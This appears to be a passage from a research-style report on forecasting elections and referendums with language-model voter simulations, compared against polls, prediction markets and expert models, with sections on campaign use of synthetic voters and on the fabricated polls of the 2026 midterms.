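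The totals also give a rough estimate of how many Trump voters backed their state's measure. If the same people voted in both contests and every Harris voter backed the measure, then 27% of Trump voters in Arizona (14.4/52.8) and 31% in Nevada also backed it. If one in ten Harris voters in Arizona opposed the measure, the share of Trump voters there who backed it rises to 36%. The exact share can't be calculated from election totals, because they don't link each person's votes in the two contests.

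Real simulations may follow party less rigidly, but Bang and colleagues measured excessive partisanship in ordinary personas, which makes them prone to this error. Asking for probabilities instead of single answers helps here too. If a model gives Harris voters a 95% chance of voting Yes and Trump voters a 30% chance, the forecast for Arizona is 0.472 × 95 + 0.528 × 30, or about 61%, very close to the result. If the model must choose each persona's more likely answer, every Trump voter opposes the measure and the forecast falls back to 47%.

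A simulation that predicted these two measures correctly would still have had help from recent results. Voters had already sided with abortion rights in Kansas in 2022 and Ohio in 2023, even though Trump had carried both states in 2020. A proposal on a subject with no such history would be a harder test.

### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained models to predict choices between policies instead of candidates. Their data came from a website that showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time during Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

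The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with traits such as age, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Meta's LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, at 76.7%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for guessing.

The study also compared the models with a party-line rule, under which left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing participants always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants who chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme, the kind of choice that decided the abortion measures. But the models predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the party-line rule makes no prediction, so they had evidently learned more than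 which side each participant was on.

For forecasting, the more interesting result concerns the group as a whole. The researchers gave each proposal *i* a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose proposal *i* over proposal *j*. They then tested how well a small sample reproduced the win rates among all 267 participants. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates between proposals. When a model trained on those 13 people predicted the choices of about 50 others, the figure rose to around 75%. With a 25% sample, the models added only 7 to 10 points, since the real answers already contained most of the information.

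This result is encouraging for a pollster who can afford only a few interviews about a new proposal. The models had recent answers from real Brazilians about the policies, so they did not have to guess public opinion from old text. Without fine-tuning, the models chose whichever proposal came first. Even after fine-tuning, some models often changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order. The models' predictions were also more accurate for left-wing and university-educated participants.

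Forecasting a public vote is a different task from the one in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), which estimates the preferences of 267 volunteers, not of Brazil. The volunteers ranked priorities, so a proposal could have a high win rate because the alternatives were unpopular, or a low one even if most people would have voted for it. The models filled in missing answers from one period and did not have to predict turnout or the effect of months of campaigning, whereas a referendum forecaster has to predict in January how people will vote in March. The paper presents the work as a step towards AI assistants that could represent citizens' preferences, which is a different purpose from forecasting.

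### Language models vote in Swiss referendums

Switzerland votes on national proposals up to four times a year, so it offers far more cases than most countries. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked leading language models to vote on 48 proposals from March 2021 to March 2026, using the official information for voters. The models voted without personas, and eight answered often enough to analyse.

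In the main test, with short summaries in German, GPT-5.4 agreed with the voters on 97.9% of proposals. Most of the votes had already happened when developers trained the model, so it may have memorized the results rather than forecast them. Barmettler checked for memorization by comparing agreement on votes before and after each model's release. He found no significant drop, but the two models he reports in detail had only eight later votes each, too few to rule out a drop. At the low end, Grok 4.20 agreed with the voters on 60.4% of proposals, even though it voted No on 45 of the 48.

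The study is more useful as a warning to people building these forecasts. On a questionnaire about general policy, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, as earlier research suggests. On the actual proposals, most models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Correcting a referendum forecast for a left-wing lean measured with survey questions could therefore make it worse.

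The language of the question also affected the models' answers. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across Switzerland's four national languages on 97.9% of proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick voted Yes on 54% of proposals in French and 94% in Italian. These differences did not match the real divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. If a simulation questioned each Swiss persona in its own language, a model with inconsistent answers could produce a regional split that doesn't exist among voters.

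Other studies simulate voters or survey respondents but do not forecast referendums. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulates more than 50,000 voters in 363 real votes to study whether different voting rules remain fair when AI votes for people who abstain. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025), partly funded by a consultancy, simulates participants in a 2024 Chilean survey. The simulated answers were accurate on trust in institutions, but their quality varied greatly between questions, and no question concerned a plebiscite.

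### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast from a simulated electorate before a Swiss, Chilean, Italian, Irish or US state referendum, although a small local project could easily have escaped notice. There also appears to be no such forecast for November 2026, when 39 American states had at least one measure on the ballot, according to Jacobson's *Elections, Taxes, Transgender Policy, and More*.

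Switzerland would be the best place to fill this gap. It has held about ten national votes a year recently, and pollsters publish early poll results at known times. The *20 Minuten-/Tamedia-Abstimmungsumfrage* (2026), for example, released its first figures for the March 8 votes on January 21, with separate results by party, language, age and education.

A forecaster could publish a simulated Yes share for every proposal before the first poll appears, to test whether the simulation can estimate opinion on an unfamiliar question. On the day of the first poll, the forecaster would publish a prediction of how far the final result will differ from that poll. This second forecast matters most for early detection because it predicts movement that pollsters have not yet measured.

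The forecaster could randomly give half of the simulated voters the full official booklet and the other half only the headlines they would probably have seen. If the two halves give very different answers, the forecast depends heavily on assumptions about what voters know. The forecaster should also run the simulation in a single language to check whether using several languages created artificial regional differences.

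The simulation would then have to beat some simple forecasts. One is that the result will match the first poll. Another is that support for every proposal will fall during the campaign. A third weights each party's recommendation by the party's vote share, as if everyone followed their party. To predict which side wins, a good rule would be that government proposals pass and citizens' initiatives fail, as happened on March 8, 2026.

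Two years would provide about 20 proposals. If support were equally likely to rise or fall and the votes were independent, random guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 directions right only about 2% of the time. But if support usually falls, always predicting a fall might also get 15 right. To do better than that rule, the simulation would have to identify the proposals that gain support.

Nevada offers a different kind of test because voters had to approve the abortion amendment a second time, in November 2026, before it could take effect (Corbin Girnus, 2024, *Nevadans pass proposed abortion rights amendment, question will return in 2026*). The 2024 result gave forecasters a no-change baseline of 64.4%, which had no sampling error because it came from actual votes. A simulation fixed before the second vote could have predicted whether support would rise or fall from that baseline, and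 by how much.

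## Comparing simulations with polls, prediction markets and expert forecasts

Beating a no-change baseline is the easiest test for a simulation. People can already consult polls, betting prices and expert predictions to forecast a vote, mostly for free. A simulation is worth paying for if it is more accurate than these or adds something they lack.

### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison requires forecasts made at the same time. In early September, Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026*, a forecast by a company that sells surveys, gave the Democrats about a 70% chance of winning the House. By election day it gave them 99%. Comparing a September simulation with the election-day figure would give Focaldata's forecast the advantage of two extra months of information. Verasight avoided this problem in its Senate test by using polling averages from the day it froze the simulation.

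A fair comparison also requires forecasts of the same quantity. Voting Monitor's *Michigan U.S. Senate Race 2026* mixes three different ones. On November 1 it listed the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, at 50% among chatbots, 73% in betting markets and 48% in polls, and averaged these into a "composite" of 57%. The chatbot figure is how often eight AI models named him when a supposed voter asked which candidate suited them. The market figure is his chance of winning, and the poll figure is his share of the vote. The website labels its chatbot figures as not a forecast, and the composite is not a forecast either.

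A lead in the polls can be converted into a chance of winning. If polling errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of *s* points on the margin, then

P(win) = Φ(lead / *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a typical error of about seven points on the margin in state-level races. El-Sayed's 1.8-point lead in the polls then gives him a 60% chance. The market prices for the two main candidates added up to 101%, so his 73% is really about 72%, which corresponds to a lead of 4.1 points. The market was more confident than the polls, but the two were only about two points apart.

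The evaluator should record what each forecaster had read, since a simulation that has seen the polls should be at least as accurate as they are. The evaluator must also fix the list of races beforehand. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) picked out contests in which the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead, such as the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race. Almost any other forecasting method would look good on such a list, because it includes only races where the polls did badly.

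### Why the polls missed in 2026

Polls have the great advantage of gathering new data. *ai polls are fake polls* calls this their main purpose, and says forecasters may then use the data for predictions. In 2026, the predictions were not good even though the data apparently were.

Polls from the last three weeks of the campaign had the Democrats about nine points ahead in the national House vote. Morris put their likely final lead at about 14 points, and the analyst Lakshya Jain's early estimate was about 13, according to International Business Times' *Election Polls Got The Midterm Winner Right* (2026). Across the House vote and the individual races with at least 95% of ballots counted, Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998.

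Morris ranks this as the fourth-largest miss in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Rothschild ranked it above 2016 in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026), but he was writing the day after the vote, when many ballots were still uncounted. The error was clearly systematic. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by almost ten points in Georgia and about nine in Texas and North Carolina.

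Either too few Democratic-leaning people had answered the polls, or pollsters had misjudged which respondents would vote. Morris mainly blames the second error. He weighted all adults in his own survey so that their recalled 2024 votes matched Trump's 1.5-point win. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points, almost exactly the margin the Voter Poll found among people who did vote. In September and October, the definite voters in his survey favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points.

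They also switched parties about as often as real voters did. In Morris's final poll, 9% of the definite voters who had backed Trump now supported a Democrat for the House, compared with 7% in the Voter Poll. Harris voters split 97% to 2% in both surveys.

These figures allow a rough check on how much turnout could explain. The table applies the Voter Poll's splits to two electorates. In one, Harris voters outnumber Trump voters by 5 points, as they apparently did in 2026. In the other, Trump voters outnumber Harris voters by 1.5 points, as in 2024. The 10% share for people who didn't vote in 2024 is invented.

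| Vote in 2024 | Democratic lead within the group, 2026 | Share of a Harris +5 electorate | Share of a Trump +1.5 electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 95 | 47.5% | 44.25% |
| Trump | −84 | 42.5% | 45.75% |
| Did not vote | 46 | 10% | 10% |
| **Democratic lead overall** | | **14.0** | **8.2** |

The Democratic lead differs by almost six points between the two electorates, even though nobody changes their preference. That is slightly more than the polls' whole error. The invented 10% affects both totals but not the difference between them. Pollsters whose turnout models relied heavily on past voting would have assumed an electorate closer to the second one, and Morris finds that such models seem to have done worst.

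Morris's case has weak points. He identified the "definitely" group as the accurate one after the result. In October, a pollster had little reason to trust that group, because people usually overstate how likely they are to vote. Morris concedes that his test would miss Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and also stopped answering surveys. The benchmark is not entirely independent either, because Verasight, whose interviews he uses, describes itself as a primary contributor of data to the Voter Poll. A pollster would also prefer to find that the sample was sound.

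The problem with recalled votes that Nuttycombe and colleagues identified could instead explain one or two points of the gap. Like a bad turnout model, it leaves too many Trump supporters in the final sample, so the arithmetic above cannot distinguish between the two. Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist whom Stevenson interviewed before the vote, named late developments as another possible reason for such gaps. That seems less likely here, because the definite voters already favoured the Democrats by a similar margin weeks earlier.

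Adjusting the polls to fit the theory that best explained earlier misses would have moved them further from the result. Focaldata attributes those misses to Republicans who distrust institutions, seldom answer surveys and rarely abandon their party. Of Trump's 2016 voters, 90% of those with no trust in the news media stuck with him in 2020, compared with 66% of those with at least moderate trust. Focaldata still found a seven-point gap of this kind in 2026. Many people therefore expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again, as Marc Novicoff recalls in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026).

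If Morris is right, a simulation could have beaten the polls in 2026 just by using a better turnout model. Verasight's simulation had little chance of doing so because it was calibrated to the 2024 result. The best early sign of the Democratic margin was in interviews that pollsters had already conducted, but some of their turnout models filtered it out.

### Do market prices lead the polls?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 59 cents implies roughly a 59% chance. Traders can use polls, gossip, fundraising figures or anything else, and they can react within minutes. Markets are therefore a harder test than polls of whether a simulation can detect opinion shifts early.

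Prediction market prices are only approximate probabilities. A pre-election snapshot from Polymarket's *2026 Midterms* showed the Democrats at 60% to win both chambers and 59% to win the Senate, which is impossible because winning both chambers requires winning the Senate. The prices for the four possible combinations of House and Senate control added up to 105%. Many markets are also small. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on the year's congressional races by August 10, with $133 million spent on them. That is an average of about $18,000 per market, and presumably much less in the obscure ones.

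Gruca and Rietz (2026), in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, compared two very different exchanges. The Iowa Electronic Markets cap how much each trader can invest, while Kalshi is a large commercial exchange. Gruca and Rietz tested whether one moved before the other with a vector autoregression, which predicts each market's price change from earlier changes in both. In its simplest form, the equation for Kalshi is

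ΔKₜ = a + bΔKₜ₋₁ + cΔIₜ₋₁ + error,

where ΔK and ΔI are the daily price changes on Kalshi and in Iowa. If c is reliably different from zero, yesterday's move in Iowa helps predict today's on Kalshi. A second equation reverses the roles. Neither market consistently led the other.

The coefficient b shows whether a market's price movements tend to continue. Iowa's prices showed no such momentum, as one would expect if traders absorbed news at once, but Kalshi's sometimes did. Gruca and Rietz suggest that Kalshi's size attracts hedgers, large speculators and people who buy whatever is rising. A simulation that moved before Kalshi might therefore be forecasting traders' behaviour, which could be profitable without revealing anything about voters.

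Prices on the two exchanges differed on the Senate, although both came to imply that Democratic control of both chambers was the most likely result. The study doesn't test whether prices on either exchange moved before the polls. One episode suggests that prices can move first. Chinn (2026), in *Betting on the Midterms*, observed that the Republicans' odds of holding the Senate on Polymarket fell sharply almost as soon as the Iran war began on February 28. Democrats first became the favourites on March 15. Trump's net approval in the RealClearPolitics average was still slightly better on March 9 than before the war.

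This is suggestive, but Senate control and presidential approval are different targets, and Chinn noticed the pattern in a chart six months later. A proper test would convert prices into expected margins and check whether they add information over many events, using the same regression applied to simulations. Markets clearly beat simulations at least once, in the Makerfield by-election, where traders strongly favoured the winner and most of the language models did not.

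### Forecasts that barely use polls

Political scientists have long forecast elections from the economy and past votes. Kenny and Leiter (2026), in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue*, present 17 articles on the 2026 vote, including the simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues. According to Political Science Now's *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (October 15, 2026), all 12 House forecasts favoured the Democrats, while most contributors expected a narrow Republican win in the Senate.

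*Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (Whiteley, 2026) uses data from every congressional election since the end of the Civil War. Whiteley started with many possible variables, removed those that didn't help, and estimated the model on separate periods to see whether voting patterns had changed. The model predicted that the Democrats would win 237 House seats and 47 Senate seats. A model like this has no information about the candidates, so it can't detect a shift during the campaign.

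Its House forecast still exactly matched the most likely outcome in Focaldata's election-day model, which used about 30,000 interviews as well as public polls. The polls did help for the Senate, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Date | Chance of Democratic Senate | Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteley | Before the vote | – | 47 |
| Polymarket | Undated, before the vote | 59% | 50 or 51 |
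| Polling leaders in each state | October 29 | – | 54 |
| Focaldata | November 3 | 67% | 51.5 |
| Result | | | 56 |

The third row comes from *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026), which counted the states where Democrats led the polling average, and it came closest. Focaldata also used polls, but its figure is an average over 50,000 simulated elections, in which narrow leads often disappear, whereas the count treats even a one-point lead as a full seat. Four of the seven leads were under three points. Counting leaders can do well when polls miss in the same direction in every state, but it would have done very badly if the error had gone the other way.

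Another approach is to ask ordinary people who they think will win, as Leiter and Lewis-Beck (2026) did in *Citizen forecasts and the 2026 US congressional midterm elections*. Unlike a poll response, each answer can include what the person has noticed about friends and neighbours, and it also includes whatever they have heard about the polls.

It would also be natural to compare simulations with the Metaculus crowd and with superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions that resolve by a set date. Researchers would need both groups' probabilities for many races. Senate control is a single outcome, so the difference between a Brier score of 0.17 for a 59% forecast and 0.11 for a 67% forecast is almost no evidence of who forecasts better.

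### Asking the model for the result

A language model can also act as the expert, estimating the result directly from polls, economic figures and news instead of playing thousands of voters. This takes one prompt and no turnout model, and the forecast can account for things no persona would know, such as a state's usual polling error. A simulation, however, gives other people more to check because it predicts which groups are shifting.

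Direct forecasts and persona simulations need separate scores, because success with one doesn't imply success with the other. ForecastBench, which Zhang and Stadie used in their work on leaks, lets researchers compare models' direct forecasts with those of a human crowd. But a good average score on questions about many subjects would not show that a model can estimate a vote margin, let alone that its personas behave like voters.

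There is little evidence on whether simulating people or asking the model directly gives better forecasts, and the results conflict. Simulating households worked better in Lin and colleagues' study of consumer confidence. Asking directly worked better in Neruda and colleagues' Czech backtest, but the result was probably in the model's training data. Nobody appears to have published advance forecasts of the same election using both methods with the same model and information. A direct forecast would be easy to add to any test like Verasight's, since it takes one more prompt per race.

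Wheeler's experiment comes closest to testing how much direct forecasts depend on polls. Six of the ten chatbots reversed their Senate forecast when they had to answer without polls and betting markets. In the first round, the chatbots had also read Wheeler's own election model, and they agreed closely on governorships too, forecasting 24 to 27 Democratic governors.

### When agreement is not independent evidence

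Ten matching forecasts look reassuring, but Wheeler calls them "one opinion in ten costumes". The arithmetic supports him. If *n* forecasts have the same error variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

Suppose ten chatbots each have a typical error (σ) of six points. If their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of 1.9 points. If the errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, it would be 5.7 points, and the ten forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Adding more chatbots with the same correlation could not bring the error below σ√ρ, which is also about 5.7. Correlated errors may be why Morris, Leff and Enns gained almost nothing by combining GPT with Claude.

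People's forecasts depend on one another too. In *2026 Midterms*, johnbikis (2026) forecast 51 Democratic senators by blending polls, betting markets, economic and political fundamentals, and expert ratings. Traders read polls and ratings, and experts read polls when they set the ratings, so a turnout mistake repeated by many pollsters could enter the blend through three of its four inputs. Focaldata's and Polymarket's forecasts were within a seat of each other, and both were about five seats too low. According to AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026), election models generally predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size.

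A simulation weighted to match the polls, or one whose personas have read about them, would add yet another copy of the same information.

### What a combination could gain

Independence matters because even an inferior forecast can improve a better one if it makes different mistakes. In the 14 Senate races, the simulation's RMSE was 8.3 points (σₛ) and that of the polls was 6.4 (σₚ). Suppose a forecaster gives the simulation a weight of *w* and the polls the rest. The weight that minimises the RMSE of the combination is

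*w* = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₛ) / (σₚ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₚσₛ).

Here ρ is the average product of the two errors divided by σₚσₛ, so a lean that both forecasts share counts as correlation.

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Best weight on the simulation | RMSE of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5.07 |
| 0.41 | 29% | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 6.26 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 6.37 |
| 0.77 | 0% | 6.40 |

If the simulation's errors were uncorrelated with the polls' errors, adding the simulation would reduce the polls' RMSE by about a fifth, more than most improvements in polling could. Most of that gain disappears by a correlation of 0.6, and all of it at about 0.77, the ratio of the polls' RMSE to the simulation's (6.4/8.3).

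The true correlation was well above zero, because the simulation and the polls both leaned Republican, by 5.7 and 3.8 points on average. Once those leans are removed, the remaining errors have spreads of about 6.0 and 5.1 points. If *r* is the correlation between these remaining errors, then

ρ = (5.7 × 3.8 + 6.0 × 5.1 × *r*) / (8.3 × 6.4) ≈ 0.41 + 0.58*r*.

The shared lean alone thus gives 0.41. The simulation would still have improved the polls slightly if *r* was below about 0.62, meaning that it tended to err in different states from the polls. There is reason to suspect that *r* was positive, because Verasight had fitted its population to the 2024 result and many pollsters weighted by 2024 votes, so both would probably have erred most where the electorate had changed most.

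Anyone with the errors for each race can calculate *r*, but 14 races are too few to estimate it precisely. If the estimate were 0.5, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.81. The simulation would be clearly useful if the true value were near the lower end of that range, but useless if it were near the upper end. The real uncertainty is even greater because neighbouring races are not independent.

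A forecaster also has to choose the weight before the election, without knowing either RMSE. Many would weight the two forecasts equally. In these 14 races, an equal-weight average would have beaten the polls only if ρ was below 0.51, which means an *r* below about 0.17. No weighted average could have removed the shared lean, because one forecast was 5.7 points too Republican and the other was 3.8 points too Republican, so any mixture of them is at least 3.8 points too Republican.

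The House forecasts are the opposite case. Averaging the simulation by Jonaitis and colleagues with the polls gives a Democratic lead within half a point of the result Morris expects, because one forecast is above his figure and the other is below it. But if the simulation has a fixed Democratic lean of about ten points, averaging only adds five points to the Democratic margin in the polls. Adding five points would have missed by about nine points in 2020.

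Early detection depends on a different correlation, between errors in predicted *changes*, which a constant bias does not affect. Measuring it would require a simulation and a polling average that both ran for months, with neither fitted to the other. Neither the Senate test nor the House simulation ran long enough.

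## What happens when campaigns and voters act on simulated forecasts

Campaigns can use simulations before anyone has shown that they detect shifts early. A party with one day to choose among three slogans may ask simulated voters, and a news site may publish their answers as public opinion. A campaign that privately relies on a bad simulation can spend money targeting the wrong voters. A published forecast can also change the vote, because voters may react to it.

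### Simulations inside campaigns

It is unclear how many campaigns use simulated voters. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Nate Silver's website, Silver Bulletin, that any campaigns doing so were "keeping it incredibly quiet". Republicans may be more willing to try. Most of the clients that Aaru, a simulation company, talks about are businesses such as McDonald's. Hagner had also heard that early experimenters could not make their personas as racist, sexist or negative as real people. A campaign that tested an opponent's attack on such personas would probably underestimate the damage.

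The polling company Ipsos tried AI personas during Britain's 2024 general election. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, reading local candidates' statements led four in five personas to prefer a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, while summaries of the televised debates had little effect. The personas probably overreacted to the text they read, as Bang and colleagues found with news items, but a party that believed the result would put its money into local leaflets. Ipsos thought the personas were most useful for early creative work.

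*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may replace a focus group, a guided discussion among six to ten people, with a simulated one. The rules depend first on the party's purpose. If it wants to learn how voters make sense of politics together, it should always use real people, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and drop minority views. If it wants to compare messages it has already written, a simulation may help, but the party needs more evidence when a mistake would be more serious.

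| Decision | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Brainstorming, rough shortlists | Personas written from a prompt |
| Limited and reversible | Scheduling, allocating resources | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected with some human answers |
| High stakes | Paid advertising, targeting | Personas corrected with human answers, then a test on real people before launch |

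Novelli told Karpas (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026) that a party should not base a high-stakes choice, such as whether to join an alliance, on a simulation.

The paper illustrates the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages for swing voters. The simulation ranks message A first, B second and C last. Real focus groups then prefer B, and their doubts about A differ from those in the simulation. The campaign uses the simulation again to rehearse attacks on B, finds a weakness over cost, rewrites the message and tests it again on real voters.

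This campaign finds B only because it took more than one message to the focus groups. It drops C without showing it to any voters, so it would never learn whether the simulation was wrong about C. A campaign could cheaply check for such errors by including one randomly chosen rejected message in every human test.

Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, refining messages meant to keep people from voting, and refining disinformation. They admit that naming these uses won't prevent them. The first ban would also be hard to apply, because campaigns normally try to win over the other side's voters, often by criticising their party.

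They also worry that a party's staff may lose the skill of telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm after several elections of using simulations instead of focus groups. A simulation takes hours and a round of focus groups takes weeks, so a campaign under pressure will usually choose the simulation. Staff who had lost the skill could not relearn it in the middle of a crisis.

### When the model is wrong about a group

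Large errors for particular groups do more harm in a campaign than in a national forecast, where they may cancel out. Suppose a campaign can pay for 100,000 home visits. Visits win votes from 2% of young people who didn't vote last time and 1% of older undecided voters, but the simulation reverses these figures. If the campaign visits only the older voters as a result, it gains 1,000 votes instead of 2,000.

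The campaign might never notice the mistake. It would see the 1,000 votes it had won and conclude that the plan had worked, with no visits to young people for comparison. If it used the results to update its simulation, it would add data about older voters but none about the young. Over several elections, a party could come to neglect a group because a simulation had once represented it inaccurately. Visiting some people chosen at random would give the campaign a chance to discover the mistake.

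Nobody has documented a campaign making this error with simulated voters, but the groups most at risk are known. Pew's synthetic surveys had especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, and Verasight's Senate simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, all groups a campaign might want to win over. Silver says that if he ran a campaign, he would spend more on finding a representative sample of hard-to-reach voters and then hire analysts to study data his competitors didn't have.

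A wrong answer can also be hard to spot. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a column for the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter imagines a manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters now think. The reply lists the arguments that worked and the groups that shifted. Porter worries that such replies usually sound reasonable, so staff have no obvious reason to question them.

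### Can a published forecast be correct?

A published forecast may draw voters towards the candidate it shows ahead (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one it shows behind (an underdog effect). Either effect would change the result being forecast. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that a public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster knows how voters will react to it and publishes the number that will be right after they have reacted.

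Suppose a candidate will get 49% if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the vote. If F is the forecast and V the vote,

V = 49 + 0.2(F − 50).

The forecast is correct when V equals F. Solving F = 39 + 0.2F gives 48.75%.

| Published forecast | Resulting vote | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 48.75% | 48.75% | 0 |
| 50% | 49% | 1 |
| 53% | 49.6% | 3.4 |
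| 55% | 50% | 5 |

Publishing 53% helps the candidate by 0.85 points compared with the correct forecast, but the candidate still loses. The supporters would have to publish 55% to reach a tie. The gain also fades if honest forecasts follow. Once a pollster measures support at 49.6% and publishes that figure, support falls to 48.92%, and further rounds bring it closer to 48.75%.

Simon's general argument requires only that the vote responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A graph of the actual vote share against the forecast must then cross the line where the two are equal, somewhere between 0% and 100%, and the crossing point is a correct forecast. If the vote does jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, every forecast would be wrong if a candidate got 49% whenever the forecast was 50% or more, because supporters became complacent, and 51% whenever it was lower, because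 they turned out in force.

In practice, forecasters don't know the size of the reaction and are not the only people publishing numbers, but the argument still matters for testing simulations. Suppose a published simulation puts a candidate four points above the polls for no good reason, and voters react as in the example, raising support by 0.8 points. The regression test for added information would give a coefficient of 0.2, and the simulation would seem to have predicted a shift that its publication caused. A forecaster could check for this by choosing half of the forecasts at random, publishing only a hash of each at first, and revealing them later. A simulation with real information about voters should predict movement in the polls equally well whether or not the forecast was published.

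### How strongly voters react

A reaction of 0.2 points per point of forecast is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and researchers have not agreed on a figure. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute bandwagon voting to mental shortcuts and underdog voting to a sense of fairness, and note that published studies differ on how strong each effect is.

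Experiments more often find bandwagon effects. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it, whether the party was large or small. The experiment found no sign of an underdog effect. Besco (2016) found that American partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often discussed their vote with others.

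Outside experiments, cause and effect are hard to separate. Bartels, in *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, used surveys from the 1980 American primaries and concluded that bandwagons were important. But people also tended to expect their favourite to win, so the link between expecting a victory and supporting the candidate is partly wishful thinking. Primaries should also be unusually open to bandwagons, because voters can't choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one.

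How a forecast is presented may matter as much as what it predicts. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and reduced voting within the experiment. Simulations could make this problem worse by overstating the leader's chances. With a typical error of seven points on the margin, a four-point lead (52% to 48%) gives the leader a 72% chance of winning. A seller who wrongly treated 5,000 personas as a random sample of 5,000 people would put that chance at 99.8%, and the trailing side's supporters might reasonably see little point in voting.

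Any one false forecast probably has little effect on an election, because most voters never see it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a forecast that was four points too high reached 8% of voters, and they reacted as strongly as in the example, the candidate would gain 0.06 points. A forecast repeated across television and social media would reach far more people, but it would also compete with other forecasts.

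### Invented and altered polls in 2026

Fraudulent polls reached the public twice during the 2026 midterm campaign. In August, a group calling itself Median Strategies released polls of the races for Los Angeles mayor and for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada. Mayor Karen Bass posted approvingly about one that showed her ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to its pollster, the group admitted it had invented the results. PBS News reports that the major polling averages had left out the group's polls because it had not disclosed who ran it.

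Wedgewood Polls was much better prepared. It appeared in June with a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary and released a series of general election polls in the autumn. The New York Times and the polling website FiftyPlusOne asked about its staff, methods and funding, and received plausible answers. Both added Wedgewood to their averages. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) write that they confirmed that one of the two pollsters named had worked in the industry. Wedgewood also collected donations to pay for polls.

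*Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) describes how FiftyPlusOne exposed the pollster Wedgewood. Wedgewood released a poll putting Mississippi's Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith, only four points ahead, hours after a well-known forecaster had downgraded her from "safe" to "likely". FiftyPlusOne asked for the raw data and found that the sample matched the state's population suspiciously well. It then paid $900 to run the same questionnaire with the company that Wedgewood claimed to have used. White respondents made up 48% of the new sample, compared with 67% of Wedgewood's. The identification numbers in Wedgewood's file also had the wrong format, and their order was unrelated to respondents' supposed completion times. On October 20, after FiftyPlusOne asked about its findings, Wedgewood admitted fabricating its data and called it an experiment.

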